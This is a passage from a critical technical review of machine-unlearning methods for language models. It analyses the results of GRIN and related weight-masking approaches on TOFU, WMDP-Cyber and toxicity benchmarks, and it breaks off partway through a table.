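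*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) adds noise after unlearning. It applies the noise to a copy of the unlearned model, then trains the copy to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs, a process called distillation. The noise damages knowledge that may still be in the weights, and distillation should not restore it if unlearning changed the outputs enough. With very little noise, the copy keeps any hidden knowledge, and with a great deal, distillation takes almost as much compute as training a new model. GRIN adds its noise before unlearning, so the noise cannot remove knowledge that remains after fine-tuning.

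### Noise outside the weights

RMU, one of the methods in the GRACE comparison, picks a random direction at the start and uses it to set a target for the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. It trains a few layers so that text from the forget set produces activations close to a vector of a chosen length in that direction. A second term keeps the activations on retained text near their original values. The direction stays fixed during training, and RMU adds no noise to the weights. It does not guarantee that the information is gone from the weights.

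PERMU, from Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, adds noise to the input to find out what the model would say if it could not recognise the subject. It picks the 40% of tokens in a forget example to which the model is most sensitive. Their measure of sensitivity, as defined, comes down to the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. PERMU perturbs those embeddings, runs the model with and without the noise, and trains it towards

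$$p_{\text{target}}=p_{\text{noisy}}-C\,p_{\text{clean}}$$

with $C=0.1$. The finished model runs without any noise.

In the Carmen Montenegro example, suppose the token "Historical" has a probability of 0.9 normally and 0.05 when noise obscures her name. Its target is $0.05-0.09=-0.04$. If the probability of "Romance" goes from 0.02 to 0.3, its target is 0.298. Training therefore favours a plausible wrong answer, as a retrained model would give. The negative target is a drawback because the loss, as printed, keeps pushing the probability of "Historical" down even when it is almost zero, which is a mild form of the problem with gradient ascent.

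Wang and colleagues tested PERMU on models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. The table gives their results, as percentages, for Llama-2-7B after unlearning 5% of the TOFU authors. Probability is the model's average probability for the true answer, corrected for length. NPO and PO both have a retain term here.

| Method | Forget ROUGE | Forget probability | Retain ROUGE | Retain probability | Utility |
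|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 39.6 | 14.6 | 91.6 | 96.6 | 59.3 |
| NPO | 71.3 | 84.4 | 95.7 | 97.7 | 61.6 |
| PO | 36.6 | 87.1 | 90.2 | 97.0 | 61.1 |
| PERMU | 34.9 | 39.0 | 82.8 | 84.7 | 63.5 |

PERMU lowers the probability of the forgotten answers far more than the other two methods, though not to the retrained model's level. This also holds for reworded questions, where the probability is 31.6%, compared with 61.5% for NPO and 12.3% for the retrained model. PERMU has the highest overall utility, and Wang and colleagues say it effectively preserves retained knowledge. But its ROUGE on the retained authors is about nine points below the retrained model's, which better scores on real authors and world facts offset in the average.

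The comparison probably also favours PERMU. Wang and colleagues adjusted each method's learning rate to reach similar utility, and NPO still gave the answers it was meant to forget a probability of 84%, so it had barely unlearned them. A stronger NPO run would have forgotten more and might have lowered its retain scores towards PERMU's.

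## What GRIN's experiments show about forgetting and utility

Anjarlekar and Pombra claim that GRIN improves unlearning while maintaining the model's utility. They compare it with other ways of choosing weights across three tasks and three unlearning losses. How well their results support the claim depends mostly on the loss. GRIN's advantage is clearest with PO on TOFU. With Grad-Diff on the same data, it preserves more utility mainly because it forgets less.

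### The set-up

The TOFU experiments use Llama-2-7B-chat, the WMDP-Cyber experiments use Zephyr-7B-Beta, and the SafePKU experiments use both. For every task, Anjarlekar and Pombra search over learning rates between 0.000005 and 0.00005 and train for 5 or 10 epochs.

The GRIN paper doesn't report which score was used to choose the best settings. Choosing by retention favors weaker unlearning, while choosing by forgetting favors stronger unlearning. Two equally good methods can therefore end up at very different points on the trade-off between forgetting and retention.

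The experiments mainly compare GRIN with training all the weights, a random mask, a mask that selects the weights with the largest forget gradients, and WAGLE. Anjarlekar and Pombra also test LoRA, a pruning method called Wanda, the last layers alone and the largest-magnitude weights. Most of these barely changed the model in the TOFU runs with Grad-Diff and NPO. LoRA, for example, left the forget ROUGE at 0.98, where it started. Tian and colleagues unlearned successfully with LoRA and a similar loss, so the learning rates in the GRIN experiments may have been too low for LoRA. GRIN's lead over these methods therefore means little, and the tables below omit them.

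Anjarlekar and Pombra write that they ran each experiment three times and averaged the results, but the scores look more like those of single runs. TOFU's world-facts set has 117 questions, so the cosine similarity accuracy of one run must be a whole number of correct answers divided by 117. An average of three differing runs would usually fall between two of these values. In the main TOFU table, the scores of all ten unlearned models match whole numbers of correct answers, such as 0.829 (97), 0.838 (98) and 0.855 (100). If each average had a one-in-three chance of matching a whole number, all ten would match about once in 59,000 times. Either the three runs agreed almost perfectly every time, or the table contains single runs. In both cases, readers can't tell how much the results vary.

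### PO on TOFU

The table gives ROUGE scores after forgetting 10% of the authors with PO.

| Weights trained | Forget set | Retained authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.951 | 0.900 |
| All | 0.084 | 0.908 | 0.951 | 0.900 |
| All, with noise | 0.072 | 0.915 | 0.928 | 0.900 |
| Random mask | 0.092 | 0.903 | 0.921 | 0.870 |
| Largest forget gradients | 0.083 | 0.911 | 0.933 | 0.896 |
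| WAGLE | 0.114 | 0.942 | 0.933 | 0.896 |
| GRIN | 0.076 | 0.956 | 0.941 | 0.875 |

The forget scores are close, so the comparison of utility is fairly clean. GRIN lost 0.026 on the retained authors, while training all the weights lost 0.074, nearly three times as much. Keyword accuracy was also higher for GRIN, at 0.933 compared with 0.870 for training all the weights.

Much of the difference could come from mistaken refusals. PO teaches the model to refuse questions about 20 authors, and the model may also refuse some questions about the other 180. If a mistaken refusal scores about as low as a refusal on the forget set, and refusals cause the whole loss, then the fully trained model refuses about 8% of the questions it should answer and GRIN's model refuses about 3%. Keyword accuracy gives similar estimates of 9% and 2%. Anjarlekar and Pombra do not count refusals, so this explanation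 is a guess.

Training all the weights preserved slightly more knowledge of real authors and world facts than GRIN did. Anjarlekar and Pombra describe this lead as marginal and limited to certain metrics. It appeared on all six measures, but it was small. On world facts, cosine similarity accuracy was 0.863 when all the weights were trained and 0.838 with GRIN, a difference of three questions out of 117.

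Anjarlekar and Pombra also include an example in which GRIN refuses to name a book by a forgotten author, while WAGLE and the fully trained model still give its title. This example is unusual, because on average the fully trained model reproduced only 2.7% of the key facts about forgotten authors, WAGLE 3.6% and GRIN 1.5%.

The results for smaller forget sets add less support than they might, because the tables contain two sets of duplicated figures. In one, GRIN and the random mask have identical utility figures when 5% of the authors are forgotten. Anjarlekar and Pombra's claim that GRIN has the highest utility in this setting depends on those figures. If they belong to the random mask, then the random mask scored higher than the gradient-ratio mask without noise on the retained authors, and GRIN's own utility is unknown.

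The other duplication is in the results for training all the weights. The ten utility figures for forgetting 5% of the authors are identical to those for forgetting 1%, including 0.798 for cosine similarity accuracy and 0.866 for keyword accuracy on the retained authors. The forget scores differ, so these were presumably separate runs, and at least one set of utility figures is probably wrong.

Such comparisons may be unstable, judging by WAGLE's scores. Its retain ROUGE was 0.942 after forgetting 20 authors but only 0.876 after forgetting ten, although forgetting fewer authors should normally do less harm. That gap of 0.066 is larger than GRIN's lead of 0.048 over training all the weights. With PO, the results therefore support the utility claim for the retained invented authors at only one forget-set size, and they provide no support for it on knowledge outside TOFU's fiction.

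### Grad-Diff on TOFU

With Grad-Diff, the methods forgot very different amounts. The table again concerns forgetting 10% of the authors.

| Weights trained | ROUGE: forget / retain | Keyword accuracy: forget / retain |
|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 0.980 / 0.980 | 0.950 / 0.956 |
| All | 0.520 / 0.736 | 0.310 / 0.600 |
| Random mask | 0.610 / 0.740 | 0.395 / 0.610 |
| Largest forget gradients | 0.648 / 0.795 | 0.461 / 0.701 |
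| WAGLE | 0.600 / 0.775 | 0.400 / 0.665 |
| GRIN | 0.722 / 0.842 | 0.577 / 0.778 |

Of the methods compared, GRIN preserved the most utility but forgot the least. The model's answers still contained 58% of the key facts it was supposed to forget, which probably wouldn't satisfy an author who had asked for their work to be erased.

One way to judge the trade-off is to compare GRIN with a method that involves no skill at all. Imagine a system that sends each question at random to one of two models: the original model 44% of the time, and the fully trained model the rest. Its average ROUGE would be

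$$0.44\times0.980+0.56\times0.520=0.722$$

on the forget set and

$$0.44\times0.980+0.56\times0.736=0.843$$

on the retain set. GRIN scored 0.722 and 0.842. On keyword accuracy, GRIN did slightly better than the mixture, with 0.577 against 0.592 on the forget set and 0.778 against 0.757 on the retain set.

This mixture would be useless for unlearning, since it often uses a model that has forgotten nothing. But it shows that GRIN's higher retention does not require a better choice of weights. Training all the weights for fewer steps could plausibly have produced the same levels of forgetting and retention.

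The gradient-ratio score fares better than the random mask in this comparison. At the random mask's forget ROUGE of 0.61, a mixture would keep 0.784 of the retain ROUGE, but the random mask kept only 0.740. The score may therefore have avoided some of the damage that an arbitrary mask causes. However, these results do not establish that it preserves utility better than training all the weights, because no two runs forgot equally.

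### NPO on TOFU

NPO caused much more forgetting, and all the methods removed a lot of knowledge about the retained authors. The table gives ROUGE scores after forgetting 10% of the authors.

| Weights trained | Forget set | Retained authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.951 | 0.896 |
| All | 0.017 | 0.465 | 0.750 | 0.836 |
| All, with noise | 0.033 | 0.605 | 0.816 | 0.876 |
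| Random mask | 0.350 | 0.530 | 0.850 | 0.830 |
| Largest forget gradients | 0.050 | 0.371 | 0.650 | 0.848 |
| WAGLE | 0.045 | 0.387 | 0.637 | 0.825 |
| GRIN | 0.390 | 0.550 | 0.870 | 0.850 |

Anjarlekar and Pombra write that GRIN preserves utility better than the other methods here. This holds for real authors, but training all the weights with noise gave higher ROUGE scores on the retained authors and world facts. It also caused far more forgetting by the standard Anjarlekar and Pombra use. Its keyword accuracy on the retained authors was 0.428, compared with 0.34 for GRIN. GRIN had higher cosine similarity accuracy for those authors, at 0.73 against 0.703, but the random mask scored higher still, at 0.745.

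GRIN does worse on the mixture test this time. Answering 38% of questions with the original model and the rest with the fully trained noisy model would give a forget ROUGE of about 0.39, the same as GRIN's. This mixture would score about 0.75 on the retained authors, where GRIN scored 0.55, and about 0.87 on real authors, where GRIN also scored 0.87.

GRIN looks better if the aim is to imitate a retrained model, because its forget score is close to what such a model would get, but its retain score is much lower. In the PERMU experiments, the model retrained without 5% of the authors had a retain ROUGE of 0.916. GRIN's score is about 0.37 below that, while the version that uses all the weights with noise is 0.31 below.

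Even the match on the forget set could be misleading, because an average of 0.39 might combine perfectly remembered answers with gibberish. GRIN's model gave 12% of the key facts about the forgotten authors, but we would need TOFU's untrained or retrained baseline to judge whether that is more than guessing. The utility claim holds for real authors with this loss, but fails for the authors about whom unlearning damaged the model's answers most.

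### Cyber knowledge

How well GRIN appears to work on WMDP-Cyber depends on which of the two losses is used. The table shows accuracy on the cyber questions, where chance is 25%, followed by accuracy on MMLU. Before unlearning, Zephyr scored 45% on the cyber questions and 58.5% on MMLU.

| Weights trained | NPO: cyber / MMLU | Grad-Diff: cyber / MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| All | 28.2 / 57.1 | 25.2 / 58.0 |
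| Random mask | 34.0 / 58.0 | 26.1 / 57.7 |
| WAGLE | 27.4 / 56.2 | 27.4 / 56.0 |
| GRIN | 26.0 / 57.7 | 25.2 / 58.0 |

With NPO, GRIN produced more forgetting than any other method. It also had a higher MMLU score than all of them except the random mask, which produced much less forgetting. A successful method should show this pattern, but GRIN's lead over training all the weights was 2.2 percentage points on the cyber questions and 0.6 on MMLU. If the two cyber scores are treated as independent, sampling error alone gives the 2.2-point difference a standard error of about 1.4 points.

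With Grad-Diff, GRIN scores the same as training all the weights. Anjarlekar and Pombra nevertheless write that GRIN clearly performs best on both forgetting and utility. The table also shows that Grad-Diff on all the weights, with no mask or noise, did slightly better on both measures than GRIN with NPO, which makes the NPO result less useful in practice. Anjarlekar and Pombra put the NPO results in the main paper and the Grad-Diff results in the supplement.

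In GRIN's tests, Grad-Diff without a mask lost only half a point on MMLU, which left almost nothing for a mask to improve. Adding WAGLE's mask lowered the score from 58.0% to 56.0%. In Jia and colleagues' own tests, the same loss function did far more damage without a mask, and WAGLE's mask prevented most of it. The benefit of a mask evidently depends on how well researchers tune the unmasked baseline.

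An MMLU average can also hide damage to knowledge near the forgotten topic. If the model's accuracy fell from 70% to 25% in one subject, such as computer security, an equally weighted average over 57 subjects would fall by only 0.8 points. GRIN could therefore protect general knowledge well but destroy legitimate security knowledge, with little change in the published score. The available measures support the utility claim only weakly with NPO, and with Grad-Diff they show GRIN preserving utility no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

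### Toxicity

The SafePKU experiments used PO and damaged Zephyr severely. All the methods in the table reduced the toxic rate on the forget data from 3.3% to zero.

| Weights trained | Perplexity | BoolQ | HellaSwag | OpenBookQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 9.77 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| All | 71.45 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Random mask | 30.00 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
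| WAGLE | 42.50 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| GRIN | 43.30 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

GRIN damaged the model less than training all the weights did, but it still raised perplexity to more than four times the original. The model also lost nearly half of its advantage over random guessing on BoolQ, which has two possible answers, and all of it on OpenBookQA, which has four. Anjarlekar and Pombra describe GRIN as preserving strong performance on tasks such as BoolQ and HellaSwag.

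Whether GRIN beats the other masks depends on the measure. WAGLE was slightly better on perplexity, BoolQ and TruthfulQA, and GRIN was better on HellaSwag and OpenBookQA. The random mask had the lowest perplexity but also the lowest BoolQ score. The resulting model apparently still predicted ordinary text fairly well but answered yes-or-no questions only slightly better than chance.

A published sample of GRIN's output is consistent with the high perplexity. The model begins a story and then drifts into garbled refusals, including "I'm not the right source for responses on that switch, let's topic something else". The classifier can count such text as safe even though it isn't a good refusal.

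Llama-2 degraded less, and the choice of weights made little difference. Its perplexity rose from 15.7 to 29.8 with GRIN, 32.6 with all the weights and 27.4 with a random mask. BoolQ accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.74 with every method. On a second set of harmful prompts, the toxic rate fell from 3% to 1% with GRIN and to zero with all the weights.

GRIN preserves more of Zephyr's utility than full fine-tuning does, but "maintaining utility" describes neither result well, especially given how little toxicity there was to remove.

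### Other irregularities in the tables

Some figures differ between tables even for the original model, before any unlearning. On real authors, the TOFU model has a keyword accuracy of 0.923 in the PO and NPO tables but 0.88 in the Grad-Diff table, although the model and questions should be the same. GRIN's score of 0.88 in the PO table is about four points below the first baseline and equal to the second.

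The truth-ratio column has a larger discrepancy. For the original model and the same 10% of authors, the entry is 0.404 in the PO table and 0.6 in the Grad-Diff table. The column should contain one minus the truth ratio, but the Grad-Diff table probably contains the ratio itself, since one minus 0.404 is 0.596. If the label were correct, Grad-Diff would have made every successfully changed model remember the authors better, which contradicts the falls in ROUGE and keyword accuracy.

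Two smaller entries are also doubtful. On Zephyr's second set of harmful prompts, GRIN has a toxic rate of 1% but an average toxicity score of zero. If the classifier counts text as toxic above a score of 0.5, a 1% toxic rate would make the average at least 0.005. After forgetting 1% of the authors, LoRA has a cosine similarity accuracy of 0.057 on world facts but a keyword accuracy of 0.86, so the 0.057 may be a misprint.

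Most of these problems look like mistakes in copying or labelling, and the main PO comparison doesn't depend on them. They don't show that GRIN fails, but they make differences of a few hundredths hard to trust without the original output files.

### Publication and outside tests

GRIN has been public as a preprint since August 2025. *Ameya Anjarlekar*, an online bibliography of its first author, lists the preprint but no conference or journal version, though the list ends in 2025 and would not include later publications. There appear to be no corrected tables, public code or independent replication.

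The closest test by other researchers is Huang and Wang's work on medical images, for which they have released their code. Their full method uses the gradient ratio without GRIN's noise. It matched a retrained model on brain scans but did slightly worse on skin images, with 56.8% accuracy on the retain set against the retrained model's 59.7%.

On breast ultrasound images, however, it kept only 58.3%, compared with 86.1% for retraining and 77.1% for ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set. Seven of the nine rival methods kept more. This result contradicts Huang and Wang's claim that their method has stable accuracy across all three datasets. It shows that the ratio does not automatically protect utility, although the finding may not carry over to language models.

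Another method gives some support to the idea of training only selected weights. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) selects weights with a different gradient-based score, then applies Grad-Diff to forget 10% of TOFU. Averaged over two models and three versions of the score, selecting weights improved the truth ratio on the forget set by 14.5% and utility by 4.0% compared with training all the weights. It also nearly halved the running time. GRIN's Grad-Diff results on TOFU do not show improvements in both forgetting and utility.

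### The missing controls

The most useful addition would be a comparison at equal forgetting. The experimenters could train all the weights with Grad-Diff, save the model at regular intervals, and find where its forget ROUGE reaches GRIN's 0.722. GRIN's retain ROUGE of 0.842 would be a real gain if Grad-Diff's were 0.80 at that point, but worse than stopping early if it were 0.86. Repeating this for NPO would show whether GRIN's mask improves the trade-off between forgetting and utility or only slows the unlearning.

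GRIN's tables should also include a measure of spread. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* reports the mean and standard error over three random seeds, and three would be the minimum here. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but they could show whether a swing like WAGLE's 0.066 is normal. The runs should vary both the random mask and the order of the training data, because one random mask may happen to work better than another.

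Comparison with a retrained model would show which forget scores are too low. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) scores methods on TOFU by their distance from such a model, so a method is penalised for forgetting too much as well as too little. By that measure, GRIN's lower forget ROUGE with PO (0.076, against 0.084 from training all the weights) would not count in its favour. If the retrained model scored about 0.4, as in the PERMU experiments, both scores would be far too low.

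The paper compares its own method with eleven others, not including GRIN or WAGLE. It runs the others with the default settings of OpenUnlearning, a shared software package, and scores the final model instead of choosing a favourable stopping point. This limits selective tuning, though the default settings may suit some methods better than others. The paper uses only one seed, so it does not measure how much results vary between runs.

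Both papers also use newer models than GRIN's, which date from 2023. They cover Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models with one to eight billion weights, and Gemma 3 with 12 billion. Llama 3 models were trained on several times as many tokens as Llama 2, so they may store more knowledge in each weight. If fewer weights then matter only to the forget set, a mask would have fewer to isolate, and GRIN's advantage with PO might shrink.

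## Whether choosing the right weights matters

Anyone who uses a mask assumes that a model keeps particular knowledge in particular weights, and that changing those weights is the best way to remove it. GRIN's own experiments are a weak test of this, because the gradient-ratio mask clearly beat a random mask with only some of the loss functions. Other researchers have tested it more directly, sometimes by building models in which they know where the knowledge is. A mask may offer little benefit because its score picks the wrong weights, or because changing other weights works just as well even when it picks the right ones.

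### Selected weights against random ones

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, compared three methods of choosing weights against random selection. They worked with value vectors, each of which is one row of a feed-forward layer's second matrix. The layer's first matrix measures how strongly the input matches each of many patterns, and the layer adds each pattern's value vector to its output in proportion to the strength of the match.

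They used NPO to unlearn 10% of the fictitious authors in TOFU from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, training only 10% of the value vectors. They selected separate sets of vectors using WAGLE, MemFlex and a score based on each vector's contribution to the output ("activations"). Three randomly selected sets served as the control.

Their measures avoid the main problem with GRIN's tables, which is that no two methods forgot equally. For each choice of vectors, they unlearned almost completely, then mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in steps of 5% to get a series of models that forget progressively more. One measure is the area under the curve of retention against forgetting, both calculated from extraction strength. The other is TOFU's forget quality at the point where utility has dropped to 95% of its starting value. The published forget-quality values are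 evidently logarithms of the p-value, so those closer to zero are better.

| Value vectors trained | Llama: area | Llama: forget quality | OLMo: area | OLMo: forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | – | −20.37 | – | −21.10 |
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

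The random choice did best in every column. Its lead in area over WAGLE is within the spread between random draws (0.005) on Llama, but far outside it on OLMo. However, none of the methods unlearned well. At 95% utility, all were still very far from TOFU's passing threshold of 0.05, which is about −1.3 as a base-10 logarithm.

WAGLE normally scores single weights and MemFlex scores modules, so converting both to value vectors could have put them at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues therefore also ran WAGLE on single weights, training the top 80%. This is their closest test to GRIN, which also selects single weights and considers masks of up to 80%. WAGLE scored 0.532 for area and −13.54 for forget quality, while random masks of the same size scored 0.536 and −11.40. In two further checks, one with fewer vectors and one with RMU instead of NPO, WAGLE had a slightly larger area than random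 selection but worse forget quality.

In the main comparison, Lee and colleagues used a learning rate six times as high for the random vectors as for those selected with WAGLE or the activation score. They set the rates to reach almost complete forgetting, so both scores probably identified weights with a strong effect on the forgotten answers. But these weights also affected the retained answers, so choosing them did not improve the trade-off between forgetting and retention.

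### When the true location is known

A better score might still have beaten the random choice. To test this, Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew the right answer:

1. They fine-tuned all the weights on the retain set alone, which gives the retrained model.
2. They picked a random 10% of the value vectors as the target region and trained only those on the forget set.
3. They unlearned the result twice, once by changing the target region (the "oracle") and once by changing a different random 10%.

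Across two models, four unlearning losses and both measures, the oracle did better than the random region in 9 of 16 comparisons, about what chance would give. All the p-values were above 0.3. With NPO on Llama, for example, the area was 0.619 for the oracle and 0.625 for the random region, and forget quality was −8.56 and −9.45 respectively. A smaller test on synthetic personal records gave a similar result, with areas of 0.482 for the oracle and 0.473 for the random region.

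Lee and colleagues also tried to make the test more favorable to the oracle by training each feed-forward layer to reproduce the output of the same layer in the retrained model, rather than training on the model's answers. The random region reproduced those outputs about as well as the region that had learned the forget set.

Unlearning can work even when it changes the wrong weights. Suppose that Carmen Montenegro's name activates a value vector V, which adds 3 to the logit for "Historical". Unlearning can reduce V's contribution to zero, or it can leave V alone and train another vector, U, to contribute −3 whenever her name appears. The model's answer is the same either way, so extraction strength, forget quality and utility are also the same.

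The two models differ in what they still contain. If later training on something else halved U's contribution, the logit would recover to 1.5 in the second model but stay at zero in the first. Lee and colleagues did not train their models further after unlearning, so their results don't show whether the oracle's forgetting would have lasted longer. In their survey, Ren and colleagues classify weight-locating methods as suppression. This is surprising because the usual justification for these methods is that they reach the stored knowledge itself.

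The controlled experiment used five random seeds per setting, so a p-value above 0.3 does not rule out a small benefit. It also covered only feed-forward layers, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to models that learned the forget set with all their weights.

### Masks in image classifiers

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, ran a stricter version of the random-mask comparison on images. They made a ResNet-18 forget one class at a time, using SalUn's mask, a random mask of the same size, or no mask. They kept the loss, learning rate and amount of training the same each time.

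On CIFAR-10, all three versions stopped predicting the forgotten class, but the class was still easy to identify from the network's internal features. Habbati and colleagues averaged the features of five images from the forgotten class and checked how often other images of that class lay nearest to this average. The rate was 93.2% with SalUn's mask, 93.9% with the random mask and 93.6% with no mask, compared with 41.5% for a retrained network. They also found, using a statistical test, that the differences between masks were smaller than five percentage points. This is stronger evidence of similarity than the lack of a significant difference in the Lee experiments.

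On CIFAR-100, the same measure was too noisy for most of these comparisons. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the frozen features, again gave equivalent results for all three.

Habbati and colleagues also report that SalUn's masks for different classes overlap heavily, which they take as a sign that the masks are not specific to a class. Their figures don't support this well. The average Jaccard similarity between masks for two CIFAR-10 classes was 0.397. Since each mask covers half the weights, two masks share about 57% of their weights, only slightly more than the 50% that two random masks would share.

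Giving the same images random labels produced a mask that shared about 80% of its weights with the original, so the mask seems to depend more on what the images look like than on the class the network should forget. If the same were true of language models, a mask for TOFU might reflect the wording of the questions as much as the facts in the answers.

Habbati and colleagues attribute the equivalence of the masks to where the gradients are concentrated. On CIFAR-10, the last two blocks of the network and its classifier held about 92% of the squared forget gradient, so every mask mainly let through changes to the same late layers. These layers also held about 95% of the squared retain gradient.

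They tested this explanation by freezing the final block and the classifier. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0 and 4%, so forgetting at the output does not require changing the late layers. On CIFAR-100, however, the recovery rate was 59.0% with the late layers frozen and 25.5% with SalUn's mask, the same as for retraining. The choice of weights therefore affected how the network arranged its features, but the information remained in both cases, since the linear probe could still identify the forgotten class.

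It is unclear how far any of this applies to GRIN. Habbati and colleagues say they did not study transformers or language models, which may distribute gradients differently. The weights GRIN selected on TOFU were spread fairly evenly over the layers, which is some reason to doubt that concentration in late layers explains its results. Forgetting every picture of a cat is also a different task from forgetting the genre of one author's books. Finally, the study mainly examines what remains inside the network, whereas the main argument for GRIN's mask is that it protects utility.

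Habbati and colleagues also tried a mask closer to GRIN's, based on the difference between the forget and retain gradients. It was hardly more specific to the class, and it concentrated the selected weights even more in the final block. However, they tested it in only one run on one class, and GRIN divides the gradients instead of subtracting them.

### Writing personal data into known weights

The best evidence that finding the right weights matters comes from *LACUNA*, a set of models and tests by Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026). Like Lee and colleagues, they decided in advance where a model would store the information to be forgotten, but they worked with individual weights and on a much larger scale.

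They started from OLMo models with one billion and seven billion weights and continued the original training on about 7.7 billion tokens. Most of this was ordinary text. The rest consisted of articles, posts, and questions and answers about 1,200 invented people, with details such as email addresses and driver's licence numbers. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights, excluding the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two transformer blocks. Training on text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while training on ordinary text could change all the weights.

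Three of the groups supplied the forget set and the other three supplied the retain set, so the information to be forgotten went into a known 15% of the eligible weights. With only 1 or 2% of the weights per group, neither model memorised enough of the data to be useful.

The location measure compares the weights that an unlearning method changed with the weights that stored the forget set. Boglioni and colleagues scored every weight by how much it changed, or by how far the change reversed the original learning. They calculated the AUC, which is the probability that a random weight that stored the forget set scores higher than a random weight that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tried several scores for each method and reported the highest AUC, which favors the methods.

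They tested SimNPO, MemFlex and AlphaEdit, which edits feed-forward layers while trying to leave other facts unchanged. They also built an oracle that runs Grad-Diff on the true weights only. The table shows the results for email addresses, with the 1B model first and the 7B model second. "Match" is the percentage of answer tokens that the model predicts correctly, and MMLU changes are in percentage points.

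| Method | AUC | Forget match | Retain match | Retain probability (%) | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 / 0.500 | 63.2 / 37.1 | 58.8 / 69.2 | 4.5 / 1.5 | +0.1 / +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 / 0.500 | 36.8 / 1.6 | 98.0 / 100 | 1.7 / 0.0 | −1.5 / −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 / 0.512 | 17.7 / 9.8 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | −1.8 / −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.915 / 0.911 | 1.6 / 1.6 | 100 / 100 | 99.9 / 99.9 | −1.2 / −1.5 |

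The oracle forgot nearly everything, kept all the retained answers and lost little general knowledge. On the 7B model, SimNPO forgot somewhat less and lost almost 29 points on MMLU. MemFlex matched the oracle's forgetting on that model, but the probability it gave to the retained answers dropped to almost zero, even though its top predictions were still all correct. MemFlex's original tests on the KnowUnDo copyright data showed a similar mismatch.

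The oracle was not the best in every case. On phone numbers, the 7B model still matched 11.0% of the forgotten tokens after oracle unlearning, compared with 1.1% after SimNPO. (The oracle's AUC is below 1 although it changed no weights outside the true location. This would make sense if about 17% of the weights inside it had not changed either, because ties count as half.)

MemFlex's AUC of 0.500 is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because LACUNA scatters the forget set's weights at random. Every large module therefore has about the same share of them, and no choice of whole modules could do much better than chance. Boglioni and colleagues also checked the changes within the modules that MemFlex edited and found no better precision there. This shows that MemFlex doesn't single out the right weights inside a module, though it wasn't designed to.

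SimNPO trains every weight, so its result is better evidence of whether ordinary gradients concentrate changes in the right weights. They hardly did, as its AUC on the 1B model was 0.515, close to chance. It even rose slightly, to 0.519, when weights that stored the retained people also counted as correct. But if SimNPO used an optimiser like Adam, many weights would have moved by similar amounts whether or not they mattered, which would push the AUC towards chance.

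### What came back after further training

Boglioni and colleagues then tested whether the forgotten details would resurface. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on questions about other invented people, whose details it had memorised but who were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They counted how many of the 100 people in the forget set had their details leaked at least once in 200 attempts.

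The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, SimNPO leaked some, and MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked many. We would expect this if the oracle had removed V in the Carmen example and the others had mostly added something like U. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust.

Boglioni and colleagues also point out exceptions. For phone and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the test as well as the oracle did. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers on the 7B model. The 7B model generally leaked much less than the 1B model, and they are unsure whether it forgot better or their test was too weak for it. Where SimNPO and the oracle did leak, they tended to leak data about the same people, which may have been harder to forget.

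SimNPO's results fit the conclusion poorly, because its AUC was barely above chance but its forgetting was as durable as the oracle's. AlphaEdit's poor result also has a simpler explanation than bad targeting, which is that AlphaEdit had left much of the information in place before the further training began.

The experiment lacks the control that Lee and colleagues used. The oracle differs from SimNPO in its loss as well as its weights, and Boglioni and colleagues did not run Grad-Diff on all the weights or on a random 15%. Some of the oracle's advantage could therefore come from Grad-Diff itself or from changing fewer weights. Boglioni and colleagues also gave the forget and retain sets different kinds of detail, such as email addresses in one and phone numbers in the other, because some methods did badly when both sets contained the same kind. TOFU does not separate kinds of detail this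 way, so the problem is harder for GRIN there.

### Where the model looks up a fact

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024; a different group from the one behind certified data removal) argue that the method used to find the location matters. When a model answers a question about an athlete, early feed-forward layers add information about the athlete's sport to the model's internal representation, and later parts turn this into an answer. Guo and colleagues call the first stage fact lookup. They suspected that methods that trace effects on the output would mostly find the later stage, because it affects the output more directly.

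To find the lookup layers, the researchers trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The probes' accuracy rose rapidly between about the second layer and the seventh or eighth, so the researchers chose the feed-forward parts of those layers. They compared this choice with causal tracing and attribution patching, two methods that measure how much each component affects the final answer.

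One experiment made the models forget which athletes play basketball. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The multiple-choice questions test the same forgotten facts in a format that the unlearning did not use.

| Components trained | Forgotten facts | Forgotten facts, multiple choice | Retained facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
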